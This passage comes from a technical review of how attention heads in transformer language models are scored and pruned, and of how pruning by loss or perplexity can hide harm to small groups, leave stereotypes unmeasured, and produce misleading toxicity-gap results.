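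Most heads looked dispensable when removed one at a time. In the encoder, only eight removals had a significant effect, and the largest change was a drop of 0.53 from a BLEU score of 36.05. Michel and colleagues then reduced each layer to its single best head, one layer at a time. BERT lost no significant accuracy, whichever layer they reduced. Most layers of the translation model could also be reduced without much loss, but reducing the last decoder-to-encoder layer lowered the BLEU score by 13.56.

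To prune the whole model, they sorted all the heads by normalised gradient score and removed them in steps of 10%, without retraining. The translation model could lose about 20% of its heads and BERT about 40% before performance dropped noticeably, judging by the curves rather than a significance test. Beyond those points, performance fell sharply. This means that although any one layer of BERT could work with a single head, all twelve could not do so at once.

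The limit also depended on the task and the type of attention. BERT could lose up to 60% of its heads on film-review sentiment and up to 50% on judging grammar or paraphrases. In the translation model, removing more than 60% of the decoder-to-encoder heads made translation quality collapse, but BLEU was still around 30 when either of the other two types was cut to 20% of its heads.

The effects of removing a single head correlate at above 0.5 between two test sets, which suggests that the choice of heads would partly carry over to other text. But a correlation of 0.5 accounts for only a quarter of the variation, so a head that looks useless on one set may still matter on another.

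Much of BERT's tolerance for pruning seems to come from redundancy among its heads rather than from good scoring. In *Interpreting and Exploiting Functional Specialization in Multi-Head Attention under Multi-task Learning*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) trained BERT on five tasks together and removed 30% of its heads in different ways. Random removal lowered MNLI accuracy only from 83.9% to 80.7%. Removing the heads with the highest gradient scores for MNLI lowered it to 58.2%, and removing those with the highest scores for sentiment lowered it to 69.5%, so the gradient score does identify heads that a task depends on.

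### Why single-head scores do not add up

A sorted list treats the cost of removing several heads as the sum of their separate costs. Xu, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Correlation-Aware Structured Pruning for Large Language Models*, show what this leaves out. They measure damage by how far a layer's output moves, as a squared distance. For a set $S$ of heads removed from one layer, the damage is

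$$\mathbb{E}\Bigl\|\sum_{h \in S} \text{Att}_h(x)\Bigr\|^2 = \sum_{h \in S} \mathbb{E}\,\|\text{Att}_h(x)\|^2 + \sum_{a \neq b \,\in S} \mathbb{E}\bigl[\text{Att}_a(x)^{\top} \text{Att}_b(x)\bigr]$$

The first sum contains the effect of removing each head alone, and the second contains the interactions between heads. An interaction is positive when two heads write similar vectors and negative when their vectors partly cancel.

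Suppose heads A and B both write the vector (1, 0) and head C writes (0, 1.1). Removing A, B or C alone gives a squared error of 1, 1 or 1.21, so pruning the lowest-scoring heads first removes A and B. The layer then loses (2, 0), a squared error of 4, while removing A and C would have given only 2.21. The ranking leads to the worse pair because A and B were each scored with the other still in place.

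Finding the best set under this formula is NP-hard in general, so no known method solves large cases exactly in reasonable time. Xu and colleagues therefore remove one unit at a time and update the importance scores of the rest. After they remove A, B's score rises from 1 to 3 while C's stays at 1.21, so they remove C next.

In most layers of Llama-2-7B, interactions made up more than 60% of the summed absolute values of all terms. The share is this high partly because there are so many interaction terms. A layer with 32 heads has 992 of them and only 32 single-head terms, so the share can pass 60% even if a typical interaction term is a twentieth the size of a typical single-head term.

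The pruning results are better evidence. At 50% pruning, accounting for interactions reduced perplexity on Wikipedia text from 22.9 to 18.2 and raised average accuracy on seven multiple-choice tests from 40.9% to 44.9%. At 30%, the gain was smaller, and perplexity on a second collection of text got slightly worse. These experiments also pruned the feed-forward layers, so the gain is not due to heads alone. How the cuts were spread across layers mattered more. Pruning every layer at the same rate gave a perplexity of 58.8 at 50%.

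Heads in different layers also interact, and these effects are harder to predict. In *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, Rushing and Nanda (2024) replaced the output of single heads with their output on unrelated text. They compared how much the head's own vector had raised the model's raw score for the correct next token with how far that score fell without it. If a head contributes 0.5 and the score falls by only 0.2, later parts of the model have made up the other 0.3. They found this self-repair in several families of models, mostly for heads in later layers. On average it made up only part of the loss, but the amount varied widely from token to token and sometimes exceeded the head's original contribution.

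One explanation is that the model contains backup components. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) describes a later attention layer that appears to take over when an earlier one is ablated. In GPT-2, *Copy Suppression* (2023) identifies backup heads that contribute little until three name-copying heads are switched off. But it attributes 39% of the self-repair in that case to two heads that normally counteract the name-copying heads and do so less when those are switched off.

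Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that this second pattern is the general one. They weakened a signal in small steps instead of deleting it, and measured how later units responded. They tested 81 units in four models on a task of judging statements true or false. Of these, 52 opposed the signal in proportion to its strength, 16 reinforced it, and none switched on at a threshold. The units come from a selected list and the main task is narrow, so these results don't rule out true backups elsewhere.

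A counterweight of this kind can make a pruning score badly misleading. Suppose head A adds 1.0 to the correct token's score, and a later head B responds to A's signal by subtracting 0.6. Removing A alone lowers the token's score by only 0.4, because B then stops subtracting. Removing B alone raises it by 0.6, so ablation suggests the model is better off without B. But once B is gone, removing A lowers the token's score by the full 1.0. The gradient score has the same problem, because the backward pass runs through the later layers and so includes B's response.

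### Rescoring after every removal

The obvious remedy is to recompute the scores as heads are removed. *Greedy-Gnorm* does this after every removal. It scores each head by computing the gradients for its query, key and value weights and multiplying the sizes of the three gradient matrices. It removes the head with the lowest score, measures accuracy and starts again. Ranking all of BERT's heads takes 144 rounds of gradient computation instead of one. The experiments use gradients of the size of the model's output rather than of its loss, although the method would work with either.

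The paper suggests pruning until accuracy begins to fall steeply. The table gives its results at the chosen stopping points. Each head count is the reported drop in parameters divided by the number of parameters in one head.

| Model and task | Heads removed | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Reduction in model size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, financial sentiment | 117 of 144 | 96.8% | 90.1% | 23% |
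| ALBERT, MNLI | 3 of 12, shared by all layers | 84.5% | 77.8% | 5% |
| RoBERTa, sentiment of tweets | 245 of 384 | 87.8% | 86.4% | 18% |
| XLM-RoBERTa, language identification | 105 of 144 | 99.7% | 91.0% | 7% |

These are deep cuts, but except for RoBERTa, the losses are larger than the paper's phrase "competitive accuracy" suggests. BERT's error rate tripled, and XLM-RoBERTa's rose from 0.3% to 9%. Michel and colleagues had used a much stricter criterion for when to stop pruning.

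It is also unclear how much the rescoring itself contributed. Removing a head did change gradients even in other layers, but the comparisons are with attention entropy, random removal and reversed rankings. None uses the same gradient score without rescoring, which would isolate the benefit.

Another approach to overlap is to group similar heads before removing any. *Complementary Attention Head Pruning for Efficient Transformers* (Livertovsky, Somin and Singer, 2026) clusters heads by their attention patterns and keeps the one with the highest gradient score in each cluster. It then fine-tunes the pruned model for three epochs (passes over the training data). BERT's accuracy on MNLI was 84.2% with all its heads, 83.0% with 47% of them and 81.8% with 19%. Some of the rival methods had no fine-tuning after pruning, so their much lower scores are weak evidence about which heads should be kept.

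The strongest rival method learns gates and weights together. In one run on a five-way sentiment task, both methods kept 69 of BERT's 144 heads, but only 36 of those heads were the same. Their average accuracies with that many heads were 52.7% and 51.0%, so evidently quite different sets of heads can give similar accuracy.

### Removing key-value groups

In models with grouped-query attention, the engineer also has to choose the unit of removal. One option is to rank query heads separately and delete a shared key-value head only when all its query heads are gone. *EfficientLLM* (2025) uses this rule, and so do Dewage and colleagues. (*EfficientLLM* predates the work of Coello de Portugal Mecke and colleagues, who believed theirs was the first head-pruning method to handle grouped queries.) The rule allows a finer choice of heads but may save little of the memory that holds keys and values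 during text generation. In Llama-3-8B, four query heads share each key-value head, so removing half the query heads at random would allow only about one in sixteen key-value heads to be deleted.

Coello de Portugal Mecke and colleagues remove complete groups instead. They measure perplexity without each group in turn, remove the batch of groups whose absence raises it least, and repeat. Each batch has as many groups as a layer has key-value heads, which is eight in Llama-3.1-8B. A formula sets how much of the pruning falls on attention. When the target is to remove half of this model's parameters, the formula gives 40 of the 256 groups to prune. Removing them takes five rounds and 1,200 perplexity measurements, compared with 9,460 measurements if the groups were removed one at a time.

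The rest of the cut comes from the feed-forward layers, so the results mostly measure the effect of pruning those layers rather than heads. At the 50% target, perplexity on Wikipedia text rose from 8.6 to 18.2 for Qwen3-14B and from 7.6 to 15.2 for Qwen3-32B. The best competing method, which removes entire attention layers, reached 23.5 and 19.4. On Llama-3.1-8B the competitor did better, with 34.8 against 39.3. In tests on two Qwen models, removing full attention layers instead of groups generally made the results worse, which is some evidence that removing smaller units helps.

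### Deciding when to stop

Michel and colleagues tracked BLEU for translation and accuracy for BERT as they pruned. *Greedy-Gnorm* uses accuracy. Coello de Portugal Mecke and colleagues fix the size of the model in advance, choose groups by perplexity, and report perplexity and multiple-choice accuracy afterwards. Livertovsky and colleagues describe their stopping point as automatic, but it comes from a curve of how well the heads cluster, not from the model's accuracy, and it depends on a smoothing setting. On the sentiment task, changing that setting moved the share of heads kept in the larger BERT from 47% to 15%.

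A pruned model can look acceptable on one measure and poor on another. The half-size Qwen3-14B had a perplexity of 18.2, which might look tolerable, but its score on the MMLU knowledge test fell from 77.3% to 23.8%, no better than guessing among four answers. Dewage and colleagues found a similar mismatch when they removed half the heads of RoBERTa-large. Their weight-based score and a baseline using second-derivative information gave similar perplexities, 45.8 and 42.2. When they pruned versions fine-tuned to recognise paraphrases, the model pruned with the baseline still scored 81.4 out of 100, but performance collapsed with their own method.

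None of these procedures breaks down accuracy, BLEU or perplexity by who wrote the text or who it is about before determining whether to remove more heads.

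## Why harm to a group can be invisible to the score

The gradient score is an average over the calibration data, so a group that supplies few of the examples has little influence on it. Suppose every example belongs to exactly one group, and group $a$ supplies a share $p_a$ of the examples. The score is then a weighted average of group scores:

$$I_h = \sum_a p_a\, I_h^a, \qquad I_h^a = \mathbb{E}\Bigl[\,\bigl|\partial \mathcal{L}(x)/\partial \xi_h\bigr| \;\Big|\; x \in a\Bigr]$$

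Here $I_h^a$ is the score that head $h$ would have if the calibration set contained only group $a$'s examples. The equation is exact. Text that concerns no particular group can count as its own group.

### Two groups and two heads

Suppose group A supplies 90% of the calibration data and group B supplies 10%. The table shows how sensitive each group's loss is to two heads.

| | Group A | Group B | Score with 90% and 10% | Score with equal weights |
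|---|---|---|---|---|
| Head 1 | 0.10 | 0.90 | 0.18 | 0.50 |
| Head 2 | 0.22 | 0.02 | 0.20 | 0.12 |

Pruning by score removes head 1 first, although group B's loss is more sensitive to head 1 than group A's loss is to either head. If the two groups had equal weight, head 2 would be removed first. The two heads tie when group B makes up 12% of the data, and the order reverses above that share.

The shares depend on the text the engineer uses. Michel and colleagues scored their translation model on news-translation test sets from 2009 to 2012, so any kind of writing that is rare in the news would have had very little weight.

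Checking the average loss after each removal can still miss the harm. If a removal raises group B's loss by 0.5 and leaves group A's unchanged, the average rises by only 0.05. Overall perplexity goes up by 5%, while group B's goes up by 65%. *Pruning for Efficiency, Paying in Fairness* (2026) reports a similar case in the speech recognition model Whisper. After the first cut to the model's layers, the average error rate fell slightly, but the rate for Black speakers, already the highest at 27.2%, rose by 0.9 percentage points.

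An engineer who knows which group each example belongs to could compute the group scores with almost no extra computation, because the gradient score already needs a separate derivative for every example. *FairGRAPE* (2022) computes group scores for the individual weights of face-classification networks. In *Balancing Act* (2023), Hashemizadeh, Farnadi and colleagues object that scoring every weight for every group takes too much computation when the model is large or there are many groups. This objection matters little for heads, because 1,024 heads and ten groups need only 10,240 running totals.

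### Whether groups depend on different heads

The weights matter only if the model uses different heads for different groups. It clearly does for speakers of different languages. Liu, Song and colleagues (2025) computed a version of the gradient score for one language at a time in *Focusing on Language*, using Wikipedia text. This version counts only the examples on which removing the head should raise the loss.

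Researchers switched off the top 2% of heads for each language in Aya-23-8B, a multilingual model with 1,024 heads, excluding heads that scored high in every language. Switching off the Chinese heads raised perplexity on Chinese from 8.7 to 14.1, while switching off the same number of random heads raised it only to 8.9. Switching off the English heads had a smaller effect on English, raising perplexity from 8.2 to 9.6. For almost every language, perplexity rose most when its own heads were switched off.

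Languages are an extreme case, though, because they differ in vocabulary and often in script. Two dialects of English share most of their words, as do texts about men and texts about women, so the heads important for each probably overlap much more than they do across languages.

Wu, Zeng and colleagues (2022), in *FairPrune*, found a similar difference between groups of people in an image network without attention heads. The network diagnosed skin diseases from photographs, and was less accurate for patients with light skin than for patients with dark skin. Some of its weights mattered a lot for patients with dark skin and very little for patients with light skin.

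As a baseline, they also pruned with the second-derivative score from *Optimal Brain Damage*, computed on all patients together. Removing 35% of the weights narrowed the gap between the two groups from 0.073 to 0.061 in F1, a measure of accuracy that runs from 0 to 1. On a second dataset, divided by gender, removing 50% of the weights widened the gap from 0.028 to 0.038. Both changes are small, but they go in opposite directions, so a score without a group term doesn't consistently widen or narrow the gap between groups.

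Knowing where groups differ may not be enough to decide which weights to keep. *When Compression Scores Cannot Decide* (2026) found that, in three language models, inputs differed most between groups at the output matrices of the attention and feed-forward layers. But restoring pruned weights there improved perplexity less than restoring an equal number of weights in a control selection.

### What a training minimum implies

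A group score is an average of absolute values, so it does not indicate whether removing the head would hurt the group or help it. Training places a constraint on the signs. At an exact minimum of the average training loss, the signed sensitivity of every head averages to zero. Write $G_h^a$ for the signed average within group $a$. Then

$$\sum_a p_a\, G_h^a = 0, \qquad \text{so with shares of 90\% and 10\%,} \qquad G_h^B = -9\, G_h^A$$

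If removing a head would lower group A's loss by 0.01, it would, to first order, raise group B's by 0.09. Removal could equally raise group A's loss slightly and lower group B's by nine times as much.

This makes the ranking of the two heads look worse. Head 1's sensitivities of 0.10 for group A and 0.90 for group B could come from a head that every text in group B needs and every text in group A would be slightly better without. The signed averages would then be 0.10 and −0.90, which cancel exactly when weighted, yet removing head 1 would raise group B's loss by about 0.90.

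For head 2, group B's signed average can be at most 0.02 in size, so group A's can be at most about 0.002. Head 2 has an effect of 0.22 on a typical text in group A, but the effects on different texts must almost entirely cancel out. To first order, removing head 2 would hardly change the average loss of either group, but pruning by this ranking keeps head 2 and removes head 1.

The signs for head 1 could also be reversed. Removing it would then help group B a great deal, but its score would still be 0.18. Liu and colleagues found a real case in which switching off heads important for one group helped another. Mistral-7B often summarised Vietnamese articles in English, and switching off the 5% of its heads most important for English raised the share of summaries in Vietnamese from 35% to 100%.

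In a real model the cancellation is only approximate, particularly if the groups' shares differ between the training and calibration data. Removing head 2 would probably still raise the overall loss, because the loss is curved. With three or more groups, only the weighted sum of their sensitivities has to be zero, so a group's size no longer determines how its sensitivity compares with another group's.

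### A bound on the harm to each group

Tran, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Pruning has a disparate impact on model accuracy*, develop a theory of this for whole models. They define a group's excessive loss as the rise in its average loss when pruning changes the trained weights $\theta^*$ into the pruned weights $\bar\theta$, which have zeros in place of whatever was removed:

$$R(a) = J(\bar\theta; D_a) - J(\theta^*; D_a)$$

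Here $J$ is the average loss and $D_a$ is group $a$'s data. They measure unfairness as the largest difference in excessive loss between any two groups. Their main theorem is an upper bound:

$$R(a) \;\le\; \|g_a\|\,\|\bar\theta - \theta^*\| \;+\; \tfrac{1}{2}\,\lambda(H_a)\,\|\bar\theta - \theta^*\|^2 \;+\; O\bigl(\|\bar\theta - \theta^*\|^3\bigr)$$

The vector $g_a$ is the gradient of the group's loss at the trained weights, so its length measures how steep that loss is. $H_a$ is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives, and its largest eigenvalue $\lambda(H_a)$ is the curvature in the direction where the group's loss curves upward most sharply. The proof expands the group's loss in a Taylor series and replaces the slope and curvature terms with the largest values they could have for a step of length $\|\bar\theta - \theta^*\|$. This length is the same for every group because all groups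 get the same pruned model, so their bounds differ mainly through the gradient and the curvature.

Tran and colleagues connect both quantities with how well the model already performs on a group. Wrong predictions tend to produce large gradients, and uncertain ones high curvature. For a classifier with two possible answers, the bound on curvature contains the factor $p(1-p)$, where $p$ is the predicted probability. This factor is 0.25 when the model gives both answers equal probability and about 0.01 when it gives one of them 99%.

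They also argue that smaller groups have larger gradients. Their proof covers only two groups, where the claim follows from the same cancellation as before, applied to all the weights at once. With three groups, the claim can fail. Suppose the groups make up 50%, 30% and 20% of the data and have gradients of 1, 0 and −2.5 along one direction. The weighted sum is zero, but the largest group has a larger gradient than the middle one. Their experiments support the claim as a tendency. In one, the men's gradient was larger than the women's at first, but became smaller when photographs of men were repeated often enough in the training data.

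Their main illustration uses UTKFace, which has more than 20,000 photographs of faces. They trained ResNet-18, an image network, to classify the faces by ethnicity and then removed the weights with the smallest absolute values. The group labelled "White" made up 42% of the photographs, and the group labelled "Others" made up 7%. Accuracy for "White" started high, barely changed, and rose under heavy pruning. Accuracy for "Others" started much lower and fell drastically. Hashemizadeh and colleagues saw the same pattern on the training photographs when they removed 90% of a network's weights and then trained it further. Accuracy for "Others" fell by 10 percentage points more than overall accuracy.

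These experiments used magnitude pruning on image networks, not the removal of attention heads by importance. The inequality would hold for heads too, since its proof does not depend on how the engineer chose the weights to remove. But deleting a head removes its large weights as well as its small ones, so it changes the network's weights more than magnitude pruning of the same number would. The higher-order terms that the theorem leaves unspecified may then be too large to ignore.

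In the UTKFace experiment, the groups are also the labels the network predicts. A pruned network that defaults to the most common label will do better on "White" and worse on "Others". That is a real failure at this task, but a minority group might not lose as much accuracy on a task where its members' correct labels are as varied as everyone else's.

An upper bound also cannot prove that pruning harms a group. Its first term assumes the worst case, in which pruning moves the weights in the direction that raises the group's loss fastest. If pruning moves them in the opposite direction, the group's loss can fall while its bound stays just as high. With two groups at a training minimum, the gradients point in opposite directions, so if the slope term raises one group's loss, it lowers the other's. A larger gradient means that pruning can change a group's loss more, in either direction.

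Tran and colleagues propose to reduce the disparity by training the model so that every group has the same loss. Hashemizadeh and colleagues object that this ignores how the groups fared before pruning. If accuracy falls from 90% to 85% for one group and from 60% to 55% for another, the 30-point gap remains, but pruning did not widen it. They prefer to limit how far any group's drop in accuracy can exceed the model's overall drop. On unseen data, however, neither method reduced the disparities that pruning had caused.

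### Why the loss does not register a stereotype

Weighting all groups equally would still leave stereotypes out of the importance score, because a stereotype is a contrast between the model's predictions for different groups, not a loss concentrated in one group's examples. *StereoSet* (Nadeem, Bethke and Reddy, 2020) tests for such contrasts. In one item, "Girls tend to be more ___ than boys", it compares the probabilities the model gives to "soft", the stereotyped answer, and "determined". The stereotype score is the percentage of items on which the model gives the stereotyped answer the higher probability, and the ideal is 50. A third, meaningless option ("fish") is used to score the model's language ability separately.

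A head can produce such a contrast without anything in its importance score to indicate it. Take the model that favours "she" for nurses and "he" for engineers, and suppose that a single head, which affects only pronouns, raises the odds of the stereotyped pronoun from even to four to one. Let $p$ be the probability of the stereotyped pronoun, and let $y$ be 1 if the text contains that pronoun and 0 if it contains the other. The sensitivity is

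$$\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial \xi_h} = (p - y)\,\log 4$$

With the head at full strength, $p$ is 0.8, and the sensitivity is −0.28 on text that fits the stereotype and 1.11 on text that goes against it. If 80% of the text fits, the signed average is zero and the importance score is 0.44. Removing the head raises the loss from 0.50 to 0.69, so it also looks useful under ablation.

Splitting this score by gender makes no difference. If the text has as many nurses as engineers, 80% of the sentences about women fit the stereotype, and so do 80% of the sentences about men. The score is therefore 0.44 for each group, and any weighted average of the two is also 0.44.

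The score also doesn't show what a head is for. Suppose another head makes "strong tea" four times as likely as "powerful tea", in text where four writers out of five prefer "strong". It has the same sensitivities as the pronoun head and therefore the same score, even though removing the pronoun head would end a stereotype and removing the tea head would only make the model's phrasing less idiomatic. To tell them apart, an engineer would need to measure the contrast between the pronouns directly, for instance as the log-odds of the stereotyped pronoun. Removing the pronoun head lowers this value from 1.39 to 0, while removing the tea head doesn't change it.

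Nadeem and colleagues found that better language models tended to be more stereotyped. From the smallest to the largest GPT-2 they tested, the language score rose from 83.6 to 88.3 and the stereotype score from 56.4 to 60.1. They call this "unfortunate and perhaps unavoidable" as long as models learn from real-world text. But better prediction evidently doesn't always bring more stereotyping. The language score of XLNet, another early model, rose from 67.7 to 78.2 between its smaller and larger versions, while its stereotype score stayed at about 54.

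*How far can bias go?* (2024) compared OLMo 7B with its training text, which is public. The proportions of men and women that the model associated with different occupations closely followed those in the text, although women were even scarcer in the model's output.

The newer OLMo 3 shows that such skews need not mirror the labour market. Gadhia, Hoyle and Stańczak (2026), in *Analyzing Occupational Gender Bias across the LLM Training Lifecycle*, asked it for stories about workers in 15 occupations without stating the worker's gender. Except in the most male-dominated jobs, the model made the worker a woman more often than US employment figures would suggest. Training after the initial language-modelling stage raised the odds of a woman further, to about three times those of the base model by the final stage. The text for the first of these later stages had only a 7.7% surplus of female words,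 too little to explain the shift. Differences between occupations persisted throughout, so later training can shift a model's defaults without removing its stereotypes. The next-word loss rewards matching the training text, even where that text misrepresents the world.

Pruning by loss won't necessarily preserve stereotypes. Sentences in which a pronoun follows an occupation make up a small part of ordinary text. If only one calibration example in a hundred contained such a sentence, the pronoun head's score would fall from 0.44 to 0.0044, and it might be among the first heads pruned. But a head that handled pronouns in general and supplied the stereotype as a side effect would probably survive.

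### Whether balanced calibration data would be enough

The engineer could balance the calibration data, which is a reasonable response to group gaps because it changes the weights $p_a$ directly. In the two-group example, this would save head 1. It can also help in practice. *The Benchmark Illusion* (2026) found that pruned models kept more accuracy across nine languages with balanced multilingual calibration text than with English alone. But in *Less Is More?* (2025), the choice of pruning method affected fairness more than the choice of calibration set.

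Stereotypes are harder to address by rebalancing the data, because balancing the number of sentences about women and men leaves the pronoun head's score at 0.44. The engineer would also have to make half the nurses and half the engineers in the text women. The score then becomes the plain average of 0.28 and 1.11, which is 0.69. The more the data contradict the stereotype, the more important the head appears, because the gradient score counts the damage the head does as importance.

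Ablation would do better here because it keeps the sign of the change in loss. Removing the pronoun head lowers the loss on the balanced text from 0.92 to 0.69, so an engineer who ranks heads by the change in loss would remove it early. The reply is therefore partly right for this kind of score. But the benefit is easily lost if the head does anything else. Suppose the balanced sentences make up 10% of the calibration set, and removing the head raises the loss on the other 90% by 0.05. The average loss then rises by about 0.02, so the head looks worth keeping.

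The loss would not measure bias even if the calibration set contained only balanced pairs. Suppose one pruned model gives "soft" a probability of 0.08 and "determined" 0.02 in the sentence about girls, and another gives both words 0.03. The average loss on the pair is 3.22 for the first model and 3.51 for the second. An engineer choosing by loss would pick the first model, even though it makes the stereotyped word four times as likely as the other, while the second makes them equally likely. The pronoun example avoids this problem only because "he" and "she" were the only possible answers.

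Balancing the training text changes what the model learns. *Rewriting History* (2025) swapped the gender of pronouns in training documents that mentioned stereotyped professions, and the models trained on the altered text showed less gender bias. Calibration data for head pruning, by contrast, only affect which heads the engineer removes, and the remaining heads keep the weights they learned from the original text.

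*Debias-SparseGPT* (2026) separates the effect of the calibration data from the effect of the pruning criterion. It calibrates a bias-aware method and two conventional ones, Wanda and SparseGPT, on the same 4,212 pairs of stereotyped and anti-stereotyped examples from StereoSet. All three remove single weights, not heads. The two conventional methods are designed to keep each layer's output close to what it was before pruning. If they succeed on these pairs, the pruned model will keep the original model's preference for one answer over the other.

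## What performance-based head pruning does to measured bias

Two teams have pruned the same six language models by conventional scores and measured social bias before and after, using the toxicity gap. Zayed and colleagues needed a baseline for their own fairness-aware method, and Dasu, Rashid and colleagues (2025), in *Attention Pruning*, were testing a rival method. The models range from DistilGPT-2, with fewer than 90 million parameters, to Llama 2, with 7 billion. Neither team trained the models further after pruning.

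### The toxicity gap

To compute the gap, researchers give the model prompts that mention different subgroups of people, let it continue each one, and have a classifier rate the toxicity of each continuation from 0 to 1. Write $T_g$ for the average toxicity of the text about subgroup $g$, and $\bar{T}$ for the average of these values over all $n$ subgroups. The gap is

$$\text{gap} = \sum_{g} \bigl|\,T_g - \bar{T}\,\bigr|, \qquad \bar{T} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_g T_g$$

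Zayed and colleagues illustrate the gap with two prompts, one from a trans father and one from a gay father. If the continuations have toxicities of 0.6 and 0.8, the average is 0.7 and each subgroup lies 0.1 away from it, which adds up to a gap of 0.2. The gap is zero if a model is equally toxic about every subgroup, however toxic it is. A model with a gap of zero can also still describe every nurse as a woman, since a stereotype need not be toxic.

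Dasu and colleagues print the formula above. The formula in Zayed and colleagues takes the differences for each prompt and then averages them, which can give a very different number. Suppose one prompt produces toxicities of 0.8 and 0 for two subgroups, and another produces 0 and 0.8. The gap is 0.8 if calculated prompt by prompt, but zero if the toxicities are first averaged within each subgroup. The prompt-by-prompt version therefore counts chance variation between continuations as bias. Dasu and colleagues say their procedure is the same as that of Zayed and colleagues, so it is unclear whether the calculations differed.

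The prompts come from HolisticBias, a collection of 566,000 short sentences covering 13 kinds of bias. It puts different groups into the same sentences, so a difference in toxicity can't come from a difference in context. Both teams concentrated on gender, which has about 51,000 prompts, such as "I'm a trans girl." The subgroups are binary, cisgender, non-binary, queer and transgender people, so "gender bias" in these papers means differences among those subgroups, not between women and men.

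The subgroups are uneven in size. Of the 10,268 gender prompts that Dasu and colleagues used for validation, 40% concern non-binary people and 2.7% (fewer than 300) concern the binary subgroup. Each subgroup counts equally in the gap, so a noisy estimate for the smallest subgroup affects the gap as much as a precise estimate for the largest.

The classifier is a version of BERT trained on toxic online comments. Zayed and colleagues concede that it may itself be biased or inaccurate, and one of their examples suggests it is. After they pruned GPT-2 by perplexity, it continued a prompt from a trans woman with "It's a really bad word. I get asked this a lot". The classifier rated this 0.97 for toxicity, although the printed text contains no insult.

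### Measured changes in six models

Zayed and colleagues removed 2% to 20% of each model's heads. They ranked heads by the change in perplexity when each was removed, by the size of the head's weights, or by the gradient score of Michel and colleagues. They also removed heads at random.

Ranking heads by perplexity kept perplexity lowest in most cases, but it did not consistently improve fairness. Pruning by weight size raised perplexity sharply on the GPT-Neo models and Llama 2, and random pruning often left the model unusable. In most cases, conventional pruning also failed to reduce bias related to nationality, race, religion and sexual orientation in three of the smaller models.

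These results show no reliable benefit from pruning, but they do not establish that it does harm. The paper's sample continuations do not establish this either. Several pruned versions of GPT-2 produced toxic text about one subgroup and harmless text about another, but the paper includes no continuations from the unpruned model for comparison.

Dasu and colleagues give actual values. Each cell in the table contains the toxicity gap for gender, followed by perplexity on Wikipedia text.

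| Model | Unpruned | Weight magnitude | Gradient score | Search for low perplexity | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DistilGPT-2 | 0.428 at 65.3 | 0.413 at 66.6 | 0.389 at 93.6 | 0.415 at 65.3 | 0.333 at 100.7 |
| GPT-2 | 0.402 at 43.6 | 0.369 at 47.2 | 0.382 at 45.2 | 0.415 at 43.5 | 0.292 at 56.3 |
| GPT-Neo 125M | 0.399 at 35.6 | 0.193 at 5.2 million | 0.335 at 50.9 | 0.350 at 39.4 | 0.168 at 54 million |
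| GPT-Neo 1.3B | 0.435 at 17.4 | 0.384 at 51,667 | 0.393 at 17.6 | 0.420 at 18.3 | 0.406 at 17.4 |
| GPT-J 6B | 0.446 at 11.7 | 0.441 at 12.8 | 0.370 at 13.3 | 0.380 at 12.3 | 0.379 at 14.6 |
| Llama 2 7B | 0.400 at 6.8 | 0.474 at 7.75 | none | 0.405 at 6.7 | 0.377 at 9.5 |

The team could not test the gradient-based score, which is the most widely used, on Llama 2, the newest model. The software library they used could not compute gradients for the model's masked heads.

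Pruning by weight magnitude or gradient score reduced the gap in ten cases out of eleven, but this is weaker evidence of a fairness benefit than it seems, because Dasu and colleagues evidently chose the pruning rates that gave the lowest bias. They describe trying ten rates, from 2% to 20%, and choosing this way for the fairness-aware method of Zayed and colleagues. The conventional results also have a different rate for almost every model, which suggests the same selection. For random pruning, they report the best value they observed.

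Picking the lowest of ten values produces an apparent improvement even if pruning does nothing. If ten measurements vary only by chance, the lowest will on average be about 1.5 standard deviations below the true value. For unpruned GPT-2, the standard deviation over three runs was 0.010, so chance alone could lower the reported gap from 0.402 to about 0.387. Pruning by gradient score gave 0.382, which is hardly lower. Both results for DistilGPT-2 and the magnitude result for GPT-J could also be due to chance. Two falls are too large to explain this way: from 0.446 to 0.370 for GPT-J pruned by gradient score, and from 0.399 to 0.335 for GPT-Neo 125M, although GPT-Neo's perplexity also rose by 43%.

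The same selection makes the one increase more convincing. If 0.474 was the lowest gap that magnitude pruning achieved on Llama 2, the other nine rates all produced gaps at least as large. At the reported rate of 2%, removing about 20 of the model's 1,024 heads raised the gap by almost a fifth.

The "Search for low perplexity" column is a better test because the team did not choose these results for low bias. They used a version of their own method without the bias term. They trained a small neural network to predict a model's perplexity from which heads were missing, then searched for the set of heads whose removal gave the lowest predicted perplexity. The gap fell in four models, by as much as 0.066 in GPT-J, and rose in two, by 0.013 in GPT-2 and 0.005 in Llama 2. Both rises are small enough to be chance.

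Pruning for performance therefore has no consistent effect on the toxicity gap; the change depends on the model and the score. On Llama 2, a search for low perplexity left the gap almost unchanged, while ranking by weight size raised it to 0.474. Perplexity is also a poor guide to changes in the gap. Random pruning left GPT-Neo 1.3B's perplexity unchanged at 17.4 but lowered its gap from 0.435 to 0.406.

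### Why broken text can look fair

The lowest gap in the table, 0.168, comes from a model that no longer works. Guessing uniformly among the 50,257 tokens in GPT-Neo's vocabulary would give a perplexity of 50,257. After random pruning, GPT-Neo 125M had a perplexity above 54 million, about a thousand times higher. GPT-Neo 1.3B pruned by weight magnitude had a perplexity of 51,667, about as bad as uniform guessing.

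Dasu and colleagues explain that meaningless, random text has low bias by default. A classifier trained on comments written by people will probably find few recognisable insults in a jumble of words, so average toxicity falls. They also point out that low average toxicity doesn't necessarily mean a small gap, but an average close to zero does. At most $n - 1$ subgroups can lie below the average, each by no more than $\bar{T}$, and the distances above the average have the same total as those below it. The gap is the sum of all these distances, so it cannot exceed $2(n-1)\bar{T}$. With five subgroups and an average toxicity of 0.01, the gap is at most 0.08, whatever the model writes about each subgroup.

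The gap can also be small when a damaged model's text is highly toxic. If pruning makes the model ignore its prompt and produce the same abuse each time, toxicity is the same for every subgroup and the gap is zero.

This problem affects more than a few outlying results. To gather data for their search, Dasu and colleagues measured tens of thousands of randomly pruned versions of each model, with at most 10% to 20% of the heads removed. For GPT-Neo 125M, the median perplexity was 339, more than nine times that of the intact model. Llama 2 held up much better, with a median of 7.9. Choosing the pruning rate that gives the lowest bias makes the problem worse, because it favours versions that produce nonsense. This is presumably why a version of GPT-Neo 125M with a perplexity of 5.2 million was used to represent magnitude pruning.

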